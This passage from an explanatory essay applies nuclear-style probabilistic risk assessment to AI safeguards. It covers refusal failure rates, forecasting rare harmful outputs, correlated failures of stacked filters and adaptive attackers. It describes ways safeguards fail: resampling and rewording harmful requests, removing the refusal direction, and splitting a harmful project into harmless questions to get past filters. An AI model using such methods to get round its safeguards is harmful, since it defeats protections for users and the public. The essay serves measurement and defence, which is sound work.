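That ratio affects how often the reviewer fails. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), had volunteers look for a target object in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. A reviewer who does well on a test full of dangerous cases may therefore do much worse at work. Airports measure the performance of baggage screeners by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray scans, and an AI company could plant dangerous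 requests in a reviewer's queue in the same way. It would have to limit how many it planted, because each one makes dangerous requests more common and so could change the failure rate being measured.

### A learned controller with one job

In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) describes a machine-learning controller that regulates the level in a chemical plant's tank, where a conventional controller would not work. If such a controller has only a few inputs and outputs, engineers can test it for its intended use, and a conventional safety system can shut the plant down if the controller fails. Bye is far more doubtful about language models. A model that answers correctly 94% of the time may be good enough for some uses, but nuclear control needs failure rates several orders of magnitude lower.

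*An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a test at Idaho National Laboratory of a part of this narrow kind. The part was a neural network that estimated the temperature at the center of a reactor's fuel, which sensors generally cannot measure, and supplied it to the control system. The network based its estimates on the coolant's flow and its temperature above the core. An estimate counted as a failure if it was off by more than 10 °C.

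In simulated accidents in which the reactor lost some of its coolant flow, about 80,000 of the network's 510,000 estimates (16%) failed. A filter rejected any estimate that had too few similar cases in the network's training data. It rejected all the failed estimates, along with 46,227 correct ones.

By the rule of three, no misses in 80,000 failures would put the filter's miss rate below about 4 in 100,000. But the estimates came from only 255 simulated accidents, each with 2,000 closely spaced time steps, and two neighboring steps are almost the same test. If each accident counts as one demand, the upper bound is about 3/255, or 1.2%. The result also depended on the team's choice of settings, because some wrong estimates got through on the same test when the team tuned the filter to perform as well as possible on the training data.

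### Refusal of a fixed set of requests

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. This safeguard has no separate code, so the component to test is the whole model. Its failures are still easy to count on a fixed list of requests if a person or program can reliably judge which answers are harmful.

A model's output is partly random, so it may refuse a request on one try and comply on the next. The formula for a program's failure probability weights each input x by how often it occurs, P(x). For a model, the formula therefore needs another factor, q(x), the probability that request x gets a harmful answer.

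p = Σ P(x) q(x)

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured q(x) for five small open models on 313 harmful requests. They took one answer to each request with the randomness turned off, then 10,000 with it on. The table gives the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One answer each | 10,000 answers each |
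|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The first column poorly predicts how often an attacker who keeps retrying would succeed. Even q(x) applies only to one exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million in the original wording and 19% in the worst rewording. A failure rate for refusal therefore depends heavily on the mix of wordings, which a fixed list can only approximate.

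Measuring a small q(x) by repeated sampling takes many samples, so the team used importance sampling. They altered each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from this unsafe version, and then corrected for the change. If the unsafe version was 1,000 times as likely as the original to give an answer, that answer counted as a thousandth of an answer. With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no failures. The method requires access to the model's weights, and the team tried it only on single exchanges with models that do not reason before answering.

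### Extrapolating from a small test

Even good estimates of q(x) for the test requests don't cover the requests that nobody tested. Testers can search for failures, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding a failure doesn't establish its probability. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to predict the worst q(x) in a large deployment from a much smaller test.

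They gave each request a score:

ψ = −log(−log q)

The method assumes that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Under this assumption, −log q for the worst request shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst request in 100 has a q of 10^-6 and the worst in 1,000 has a q of 10^-4. The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is 10^-2.7, or 0.2%, for 10,000 requests and 10^-1.8, or 1.7%, for 100,000. Researchers could therefore forecast a serious failure even if none occurred in the test.

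To check the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the worst q among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some were so far off that the average error was a factor of about 50. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of just the top ten.

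For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues replaced q with the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little computation to calculate. That probability can be far below the true probability of harm, because a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, the average error was only a factor of 1.5. Angell and colleagues later made similar forecasts from their own estimates of q. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst case among the rest, and did so well.

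In both studies, the test requests and the deployment requests came from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, and measured the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word. The method underestimated the worst case for all eleven open models they tested. They explain that this can happen when a test lacks a rare kind of prompt. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to misbehave, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about 100. Even if the line fits the test results well, it then describes only the ordinary prompts.

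Schwarzer and Niekum suggest changing the model instead of the forecast. They trained small models so that the models' worst scores would follow the line. This cut the squared error of the forecast about 60-fold in a game where the model had to guard a password, and a gentler version of the training cut it about threefold on the toxic prompts. They warn that training a model against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of risk, and recommend checking with measurements that the training did not use.

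### Do agents have a half-life?

An agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task, so one failure probability per task is of little use unless the tasks are alike. METR had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how long each took a human. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded half the time on tasks that took a person 59 minutes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that this number works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human task time, its chance of completing a task of length t is

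S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes 80% of one-hour tasks would complete 64% of two-hour tasks.

The simplest explanation would be that a task consists of many small steps and the agent must get every one right. In a fault tree, the failure of any single step would be a minimal cut set. An engineer could measure h on medium-length tasks, where failures are common, and use it to calculate reliability on short tasks, where failures are rare. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the formula gives an 80% success rate at 19 minutes, 99% at 51 seconds and 99.9% at five seconds.

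The measured figure for 80% was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that across models, the task length for 80% success was between a sixth and a quarter of the length for 50%. With a constant failure rate, it would be about a third. METR also said it had too few tasks to measure the length for even 95% success with confidence.

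Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a Weibull curve, which engineers often use for parts whose failure rate changes with age:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that failure rates probably decline.

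Lowering k from 1 to 0.6 makes little difference near 50% success but a large one at high reliability. For an agent with a half-life of 59 minutes, it cuts the task length for 99% success from 51 seconds to three. METR's own curve, which has a different shape, fits the data about as well as the Weibull curve but predicts a 99% length about 20 times longer. Ord calls such figures "deeply uncertain". The tests contain too few easy tasks to show which curve is right. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at a failure rate of 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 easy tasks.

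An agent's failure rate can also appear to decline during a task when it is actually constant, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes for some agent and half have a half-life of 100 minutes. Overall, the agent fails 28% of tasks in the first ten minutes but only 9% of the tasks it is still working on in the sixth ten minutes, because by then it has already failed most of the hard ones. The rate never changes within any task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's and Hamilton's are compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task. Running the same task several times helps to separate these cases, but only if the early steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one.

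Zhao tested that condition with chains of simple arithmetic in which each step used the previous answer. The model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. For a second model, gpt-oss-20b, doubling the task from 48 steps to 96 lowered the success rate on the first 48 by 31.5 percentage points. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the drop for Qwen3-8B and about half for gpt-oss-20b.

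In one experiment, of the runs that reached step 19, Qwen3-8B failed in steps 19 to 24 in 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and in 13.4% when it continued to step 48. This undermines the idea that a step is a component with its own failure rate. An analyst who measured the steps in short tasks and multiplied their success rates would have overestimated the reliability of long tasks. Zhao recommends that testers record whether a run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint, because a final pass or fail cannot reveal the problem. The models tested were small and the tasks artificial, so the size of the effect may not carry over to leading agents.

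### Weights and learned features

A neural network's most obvious parts are its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Each weight has a clear boundary, but it has no failure rate of its own because nobody specified what its value should be, so it cannot fail in the way a valve can. Shorthill and colleagues point out that engineers can retrain the same network design for a different task, so its function comes mainly from its training data. An analyst therefore cannot look up a failure rate for a type of network in a table, as they could for a type of valve.

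Learned features are more promising as parts, but two analysts could draw up different lists of them for the same model. These features are patterns of activity across many artificial neurons that seem to correspond to concepts, such as a city or an insult. Researchers often extract them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe the activity as a combination of a few features at a time. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained such networks twice on the same model with different random starting points. In one large case, only about 30% of the features matched.

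The effect of a feature's failure is also hard to know. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Thomas McGrath and colleagues switched off one layer of a language model and found that later layers partly made up for the loss. An analyst can include a backup like this in a fault tree only if they know it exists.

Refusal may be the best existing candidate. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) found one pattern of activity in each of 13 open models that largely controlled whether the model refused. Removing it made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The causal link has a fairly clear boundary, but it still lacks a failure rate. That would require measuring how often the pattern is absent when a harmful request arrives, and how often the model gives a harmful answer even though the pattern is present.

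For features to serve as components, independent teams would need to find the same ones in the same model and define failure without relying on the final answer. Most importantly, they would have to measure the features' failure rates on one set of requests, combine them in a fault tree, and correctly predict how often the whole model fails on another set. The NRC made a similar comparison for reactor safety systems that had operating records. In the meantime, developers can train a detector to recognize signs of harmful requests in a model's internal activity. Testers can count the detector's misses and false alarms like those of any other filter, even if nobody fully understands the activity.

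### Three safeguards in a row

Suppose a harmful answer reaches a user only if the input filter misses the request, the model fails to refuse it, and the output filter misses the answer. The fault tree joins the three failures with AND, so they form a single minimal cut set. With invented probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, the result is

0.01 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.00001

or one harmful request in 100,000. If people make a million such requests a year, about ten will succeed.

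The rule of three gives the number of tests without a failure that would put the 95% upper bound at each value.

| Safeguard | Failure probability | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | 0.01 | 300 |
| Trained refusal | 0.02 | 150 |
| Output filter | 0.05 | 60 |
| All three together | 0.00001 | 300,000 |

Testing the safeguards separately takes 510 tests, compared with 300,000 for the complete system. In practice, testers would need more, because a safeguard that only just meets its bound will usually fail at least once in such a test. They could get a reasonable estimate of each rate by running enough tests to expect about 30 failures from each safeguard, which takes 3,000, 1,500 and 600 tests, or 5,100 in total. Seeing 30 harmful answers get past all three safeguards would take three million tests.

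The saving depends on the safeguards failing independently. To check this directly, testers would have to try the output filter on answers that had got past the other two safeguards. Collecting 600 such answers would take three million harmful requests, as many as testing the complete system.

### Harm when every part works

The main objection to this approach is that an AI system can cause harm while every part works as specified. A working pump makes a reactor safer, but a model that works well may be what an attacker wants. Suppose a cyberattack would take a skilled person eight hours. Under Ord's original formula, an agent with a half-life of one hour would complete it once in 256 attempts on average, while an agent with a half-life of eight hours would complete it half the time. The more reliable agent is therefore 128 times as likely to succeed in the attack.

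The attack can also get past the safeguards without any component failing. An attacker might split a project into individually harmless questions, and a filter that checks single requests would be right to pass each of them. This is a version of Leveson's objection to measuring software reliability. On this view, a table of failure rates covers the less important part of the problem.

A defender of PRA can reply that reactors, too, are dangerous when they work. Analysts treat the heat of the fuel as the hazard and the cooling systems and containment building as barriers, then estimate how often the barriers fail. They could likewise treat a model's capabilities as the hazard and estimate how often its safeguards let harm through. Bye makes the related point that the safety claim for a plant that uses AI can rest on conventional systems running in parallel rather than on the AI.

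The reply is a good defense of measuring safeguards, but the comparison with reactors has limits. Rasmussen's team knew how much heat and radioactive material the barriers had to contain, while developers often learn what a new model can do only by testing it, and they may miss some of its abilities. Testers also need to define a barrier's failure by the harm that gets through. If someone gets a harmful project past the filter by splitting it into harmless questions, and testers count that as a success for the filter, the measured failure rate will be too low.

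Some barriers are outside the AI system. For example, many companies that make synthetic DNA screen orders for sequences from dangerous pathogens. Testers can send these companies disguised orders and count how many get through, without needing to know which AI model, if any, helped write the order.

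## Failures that share a cause

The one-in-100,000 figure for three AI safeguards in a row holds only if the safeguards fail independently. That assumption can be misleading, as reactor engineers learned from common-cause failures, in which one cause, such as a fire, a manufacturing defect or a bad maintenance procedure, disables several parts together.

### Backups that failed together

General Electric estimated the probability of a disturbance without a shutdown at 2.4 × 10^-15, or less than one in 400 trillion. Multiplying the probabilities of five independent failures, each about one in 840, would give the same result. A probability of one in 840 is easy to justify for a relay or a circuit breaker, but it is much harder to justify the assumption that nothing ever disables all five components at once.

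AEC staff, like Epler, put the probability that the shutdown system would fail on demand at about 10^-3. If a defect like the one in the West German shutdown relays disables the system on one demand in 1,000, its failure probability is about 10^-3, even if multiplying the probabilities of independent failures gives a far smaller number. According to Wellock, Hanauer called General Electric's figure "nonsense" and told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities." All four American reactor manufacturers still maintained that a failed shutdown was not a credible event.

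In February 1983 the automatic shutdown failed twice in three days at Unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey. Either of two circuit breakers could have shut down the reactor by opening, but both stayed closed. Operators shut it down by hand both times. The NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failures to worn, improperly maintained relays. Salem was not a General Electric reactor, so the failures do not directly refute the company's estimate of 2.4 × 10^-15 per disturbance. But at that rate, the expected number of failures in ten million disturbances would be 0.000000024. In 1984 the NRC required plants to add backup equipment of a different design.

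A shared location can also link failures. On March 22, 1975, seven months before the final Reactor Safety Study, workers at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama were using a candle to look for air leaks where cables passed through a wall. The flame ignited the foam around the cables. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, and Unit 1 lost all its emergency core cooling systems. Operators kept the core covered with other pumps, including one that normally served the control rods. The cooling systems had separate pumps, but their cables ran close together, which a fault tree based on what each part does would not show.

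### The beta factor

Rasmussen's team estimated the probability of some failures with shared causes by taking the geometric mean of two extremes. For two pump trains that each fail on one demand in 100, the probability of losing both is 10^-4 if they are independent and 10^-2 if they always fail together, so the estimate is 10^-3. This method uses no data on how often pumps fail together.

The beta factor, which the engineer Karl Fleming proposed in 1975, is something analysts can estimate from records. It is the share of a part's failures that strike its twin as well. If each part fails with probability Q, then

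P(both fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The first term is the shared cause, and the second is two separate failures that happen to coincide. With a beta factor of 0.1, the two pump trains in the earlier example both fail with probability

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.00108

Adding the shared valve's 10^-4 raises the cooling system's failure probability from 2 × 10^-4 to about 1.2 × 10^-3. The estimated frequency of a core melt rises from once in five million years to once in about 850,000 years.

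The beta factor also changes which improvements are worth making. The table uses the same value of 0.1 for the valves when there are two.

| Cooling system | Failure probability if independent | With a beta factor of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two pump trains, one valve | 0.00020 | 0.00118 |
| Three pump trains, one valve | 0.00010 | 0.00110 |
| Two pump trains, two valves | 0.00010 | 0.00109 |
| Three pump trains, two valves | 0.000001 | 0.00101 |

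Together, the two additions cut the first figure nearly 200-fold but the second by only 14%. PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains that the method assumes a shared cause disables every part in the group. It might disable only two of three, so the calculation for three trains is somewhat pessimistic.

A shared cause is more likely than coincidence to make two parts fail together when the beta factor, the fraction of a part's failures that come from a shared cause, exceeds roughly Q, the part's probability of failure. As parts become more reliable, a smaller beta factor is therefore enough to make the shared cause the greater risk. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, uses a similar equation. It recommends protection channels that measure different physical quantities or use different technologies, signal paths or power sources.

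### Thin data on shared causes

American reactor analysts now mostly use the alpha factor, which allows for partial losses. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, define it for a group of m similar parts as

α_k = n_k / (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_m)

where n_k is the number of failure events in which exactly k parts fail. Suppose pairs of pumps have had 95 events that disabled one pump and five that disabled both. Then α₂ is 5/100, or 5%. The beta factor counts failed pumps instead of events, so it is 10/105, or 9.5%.

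The records come from a database that Idaho National Laboratory maintains for the NRC. *Developing Component-Specific Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Zhang, Ma and Hunter, 2022) used 269 common-cause events at American plants from 1997 to 2015. For pairs of components, the average α₂ was 0.8% for generators, 1.1% for pumps, 3.5% for valves and 9.6% for strainers. The figure for strainers is probably highest because the same debris can clog all of them.

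The α₂ estimate for motor-driven pumps that fail to start is also about 1.1%, which corresponds to a beta factor of about 2%. In the cooling example, that would double the original failure probability instead of multiplying it by six. The estimate also varies by cause, and α₂ rises to 3.5% when the analysts count only pump failures caused by the environment.

To get even these figures, analysts have to use events in groups of one size to make estimates for groups of another. The choice of prior also matters, because new events are scarce. For one set of emergency feedwater pumps, switching from a prior for all components to one for pumps lowered the estimate of α₂ from 3.7% to 2.5%.

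The data are also getting scarcer. Plants had 164 common-cause events from 1997 to 2001 and 13 from 2017 to 2020. Events that completely disabled every part in a group fell from 25 to two. The decline is good for reactors, but Ma, Zhang and colleagues warn that analysts may need a new way to estimate the factors. For Britain's gas-cooled reactors, analysts normally set beta factors with the Unified Partial Method, as Rowlands and El-Shanawany describe in *UK Experience of Developing Alpha Factors for Use in Nuclear PRA Models*. That method scores a system's defenses against shared causes, so it depends more on judgment than on counts of failures.

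### Programs written separately

Two computers running the same program have a beta factor close to 1 for design faults. One proposed remedy was N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and the computers take a majority vote.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs for the same task fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million inputs.

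Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 127 that Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates for independent failures. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. Some students had made the same mistake. For example, more than one checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, forgetting that the angle could also be 180 degrees. All the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analyzed appeared in programs from both universities.

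Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already suggested in 1985 that independently written programs fail together because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose 2% of inputs are hard, and each program has a separate 50% chance of failing on each of those and never fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 1% of inputs. Two programs both fail on 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5% of inputs, which is 50 times the 0.01% given by multiplying 1% by 1%. Half of each program's failures are shared, so the beta factor is 0.5, although neither programmer copied from the other.

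Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of the method, and his former students objected that the experiment had used students, imposed no rigorous development process and tested the programs too little. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs were more reliable than the programs in those of the critics' own experiments that reported failure rates. The critics had counted identical faults but had not tested statistically whether failures coincided. A NASA study of 20 programs, developed by a method close to the one the critics favored, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

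That answers the objection about independence, but voting can still be useful. Knight and Leveson concluded only that it may improve reliability less than the theory predicts. The critics also argued that the system gives a wrong answer only if most programs make the same mistake. Knight and Leveson replied that giving no answer is also a failure. Whether that failure is dangerous depends on the system. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps. If they disagreed by enough, the system disconnected, and the pilots could fly safely without it.

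### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Copies of one AI model also share its faults. Models from different developers are more like the students' programs, because the developers use overlapping training data and similar methods.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the missile specification to AI agents from several developers. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

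Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131. But one program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and without it the single-program average would have been about 173. Much of the benefit therefore came from outvoting that program.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test, with 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs gave 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, or 24% when one model wrote all five. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, which is a bad sign for safety because rare inputs are often the ones that matter.

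In the largest study of shared errors in question answering, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average was 60% among 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, compared with 33% if wrong answers were chosen at random. Among 349 models on another set with more options per question, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even across different developers and designs. Better models may therefore not be better checks on one another. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

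In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Other researchers have measured the correlation r between models' errors. When n answers are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation, averaging them reduces error only as much as averaging

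n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent answers. The table applies this formula to ten answers. The first two rows use correlations from *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the third from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), and the fourth from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026).

| Task | Source of the answers | Correlation of errors | Independent answers that ten are worth |
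|---|---|---|---|
| Rough numerical estimates | One small model, repeatedly | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Rough numerical estimates | Different small models | 0.59 | 1.6 |
| Forecasts | Copies of one model | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Forecasts | Different models | 0.77 | 1.3 |

The two forecasting rows come from different experiments, so they do not show that different models are more alike than copies of one.

None of these numbers is a beta factor for a safeguard. Kim and colleagues' measure applies only when both models have failed, while a beta factor describes how often the second fails when the first does. A model's errors on exam questions may also be a poor guide to which harmful requests it misses.

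### A beta factor for AI safeguards

Two identical pumps have the same failure rate, so one number describes how they fail together. A filter and a human reviewer usually have different rates. For them, the useful quantity is the share of the first safeguard's misses that the second also misses. If q₁(x) and q₂(x) are their probabilities of missing request x, and P(x) is how often that request occurs, this share is

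b = Σ P(x) q₁(x) q₂(x) / Σ P(x) q₁(x)

If the safeguards miss requests independently, b equals the second safeguard's ordinary miss rate. If b is higher, they tend to miss the same requests. For instance, two filters trained on the same English examples might both miss requests in a rare language.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a similar measure for AI models that check code written by other AI models. Testers would divide the share of the writer's own flaws that the checker misses by the share of independently planted flaws that it misses. If it missed 30% of the writer's flaws and 10% of the planted ones, the ratio would be 3, where 1 means independence. Ghanem notes that nobody has yet measured this across models that build, defend and attack the same software. He also expects conventional code analyzers and mathematical proofs to avoid the models' shared blind spots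 for the kinds of flaw these methods cover.

Testers could measure b for an input filter and an output filter by running both on every case, even when one has already blocked it. They would need a version of the model without refusal training to produce harmful answers for the output filter to check. Suppose the input filter misses 1% of harmful requests and the output filter misses 5% of harmful answers. Out of 60,000 harmful requests, the input filter would miss about 600, and if the filters were independent, about 30 of those would also get past the output filter. If 300 did, b would be 0.5.

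A link that strong would show up in a much smaller test. With 2,000 requests, the input filter would miss about 20, and about ten would get past both filters instead of the one expected if the filters failed independently. Developers therefore need far fewer tests to find that two filters are nearly duplicates than to show that they are nearly independent. Testing safeguards in pairs also does not show whether some requests defeat three at once.

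Some shared causes are unrelated to the requests. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compare seven AI safety techniques with seven general ways they could fail, and tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these failure modes. One is a developer's unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety, which could weaken several protections at once.

No set of test requests would reveal a cause like that, or a faulty software update that switches off every filter. Such causes are closer to the bad maintenance at Salem. To estimate how often they occur, analysts would need developers to record each time two or more safeguards were switched off, misconfigured or weakened together, just as reactor operators record each time one cause disables several pumps.

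## Failure rates under attack and optimization pressure

If a pump fails once in 100 tests, its operators can expect about one failure in the next 100 demands, because the events that require the pump do not depend on the test result. A failure rate is harder to interpret when somebody wants the part to fail. An attacker looks for requests that get past a filter and then sends those, which changes the demands the filter meets. Training an AI model to pass the test that measures its failure rate changes the model itself, and it can improve the test result more than it improves behavior in real use.

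### Attackers in an event tree

Rasmussen's team left sabotage out of its calculation, but after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) applied PRA to deliberate attacks. Its 2006 bioterrorism assessment, based on the reactor studies, used an event tree with 17 stages for each of 28 biological agents. Several stages were decisions by the attackers, such as which agent or type of target to choose. Experts supplied a probability for each option.

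A National Research Council committee reviewed the assessment in 2008. Its main objection, in *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*, was that the assessment treated an attacker's choice as a random event. If scientists discovered that one agent was much deadlier than they had thought, attackers would be more likely to choose it, but its probability in the event tree would stay where the experts had put it. The committee wanted analysts to work out these probabilities from what attackers want and can do, instead of asking experts to supply them at the start.

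In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), five committee members gave a simpler but less convincing version of the argument. They imagined experts using the method before September 11. The experts would have given small probabilities to the World Trade Center as the target and to airplanes as the weapon, and multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. But a small probability for any one target is reasonable when there are many targets, and an analyst would add up the risks of all of them. The objection to fixed probabilities doesn't depend on this version.

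### What the attacker finds out

Analysts of terrorism often use the formula

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

where threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds, and consequence is the damage if it does. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argued that methods based on this formula can misdirect spending on protection. One reason is that the three factors may be correlated. Suppose an attack on a site would succeed 10% of the time on well-guarded days and 90% of the time on badly guarded ones, and the two kinds of day are equally common. The average vulnerability is 50%, but an attacker who can watch the guards and wait will succeed 90% of the time.

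An attacker may also respond to the analysis. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine a defender who ranks five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the bottom two because they probably won't work and the top two because the defender may be ready for them, so the attacks ranked most likely end up with a probability of zero.

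Keeping the ranking secret does not solve the problem, because the attacker can still do research. In Brown and Cox's main example, both sides initially believe that an attack would succeed with probability 30% on target A and 60% on target B. The attacker has the resources for only one attack and wants it to succeed. A successful attack kills a million people if the target is undefended, 100,000 if the defender has concentrated on that target, and 200,000 if the defender has split the budget between both. The table gives the expected deaths.

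| Defense | Attacker does no research | Attacker learns beforehand whether B would succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600,000 | 720,000 |
| Concentrate on B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Divide between A and B | 120,000 | 144,000 |

Without research, the attacker always chooses B, so the defender should concentrate on B. With research, the attacker switches to A in the 40% of cases in which an attack on B would fail, and dividing the budget is better. The estimates of 30% and 60% are the same in both columns, so the defender could not choose correctly just by estimating them more carefully. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defense whose worst result is least bad, given everything the attacker might know, which here means dividing the budget.

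They also say that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both targets, because the chance of any attack then falls to 72%. This seems wrong by their own numbers. Every attack that went ahead would succeed, so expected deaths with no defense would be 720,000, compared with 600,000 if the attacker did no research.

Records of past attacks can mislead a defender too. In another of Brown and Cox's invented examples, some attackers are better trained than others, but only the attackers know this.

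| Attackers | Successes with method A | Successes with method B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

The defender sees only the bottom row and strengthens defenses against method A. The attackers switch to method B, which works about twice as often for both groups. Method A looked more dangerous only because the elite attackers had mostly used it.

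### The case for using PRA

Brown and Cox were responding to *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), in which Barry Ezell and colleagues defended PRA. Ezell's group argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst knows, whether the subject is a terrorist, a storm or a machine. On this view, a 30% probability of an attack on a port expresses the analyst's uncertainty about the terrorists' decision and does not imply that they choose at random. Kaplan and Garrick used the word "probability" in the same way.

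Ezell added in a later letter that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove the alternatives would work at full scale. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot consider knowledge that only the attacker has, and that one counterexample disproves a general claim. Their logic is sound, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the formula misleads people in practice.

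Ezell's group seems right that an analyst can assign a meaningful probability to somebody else's decision. But a defender also needs to know how that probability would change after each possible defense, and a single number doesn't show this. *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), by another National Research Council committee, took a middle position. It accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a suitable way to break down risk. It described risk as a function of the three, which doesn't require multiplying them as if they were independent.

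### Letting the attacker choose

The 2008 committee proposed several alternatives in the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, and advised against basing decisions on the DHS assessment until the department had corrected it. The simplest alternative is a decision tree, in which the analyst assumes that the attacker always takes the branch with the greatest expected damage. Another, the defender-attacker-defender model, also includes the defender's choices:

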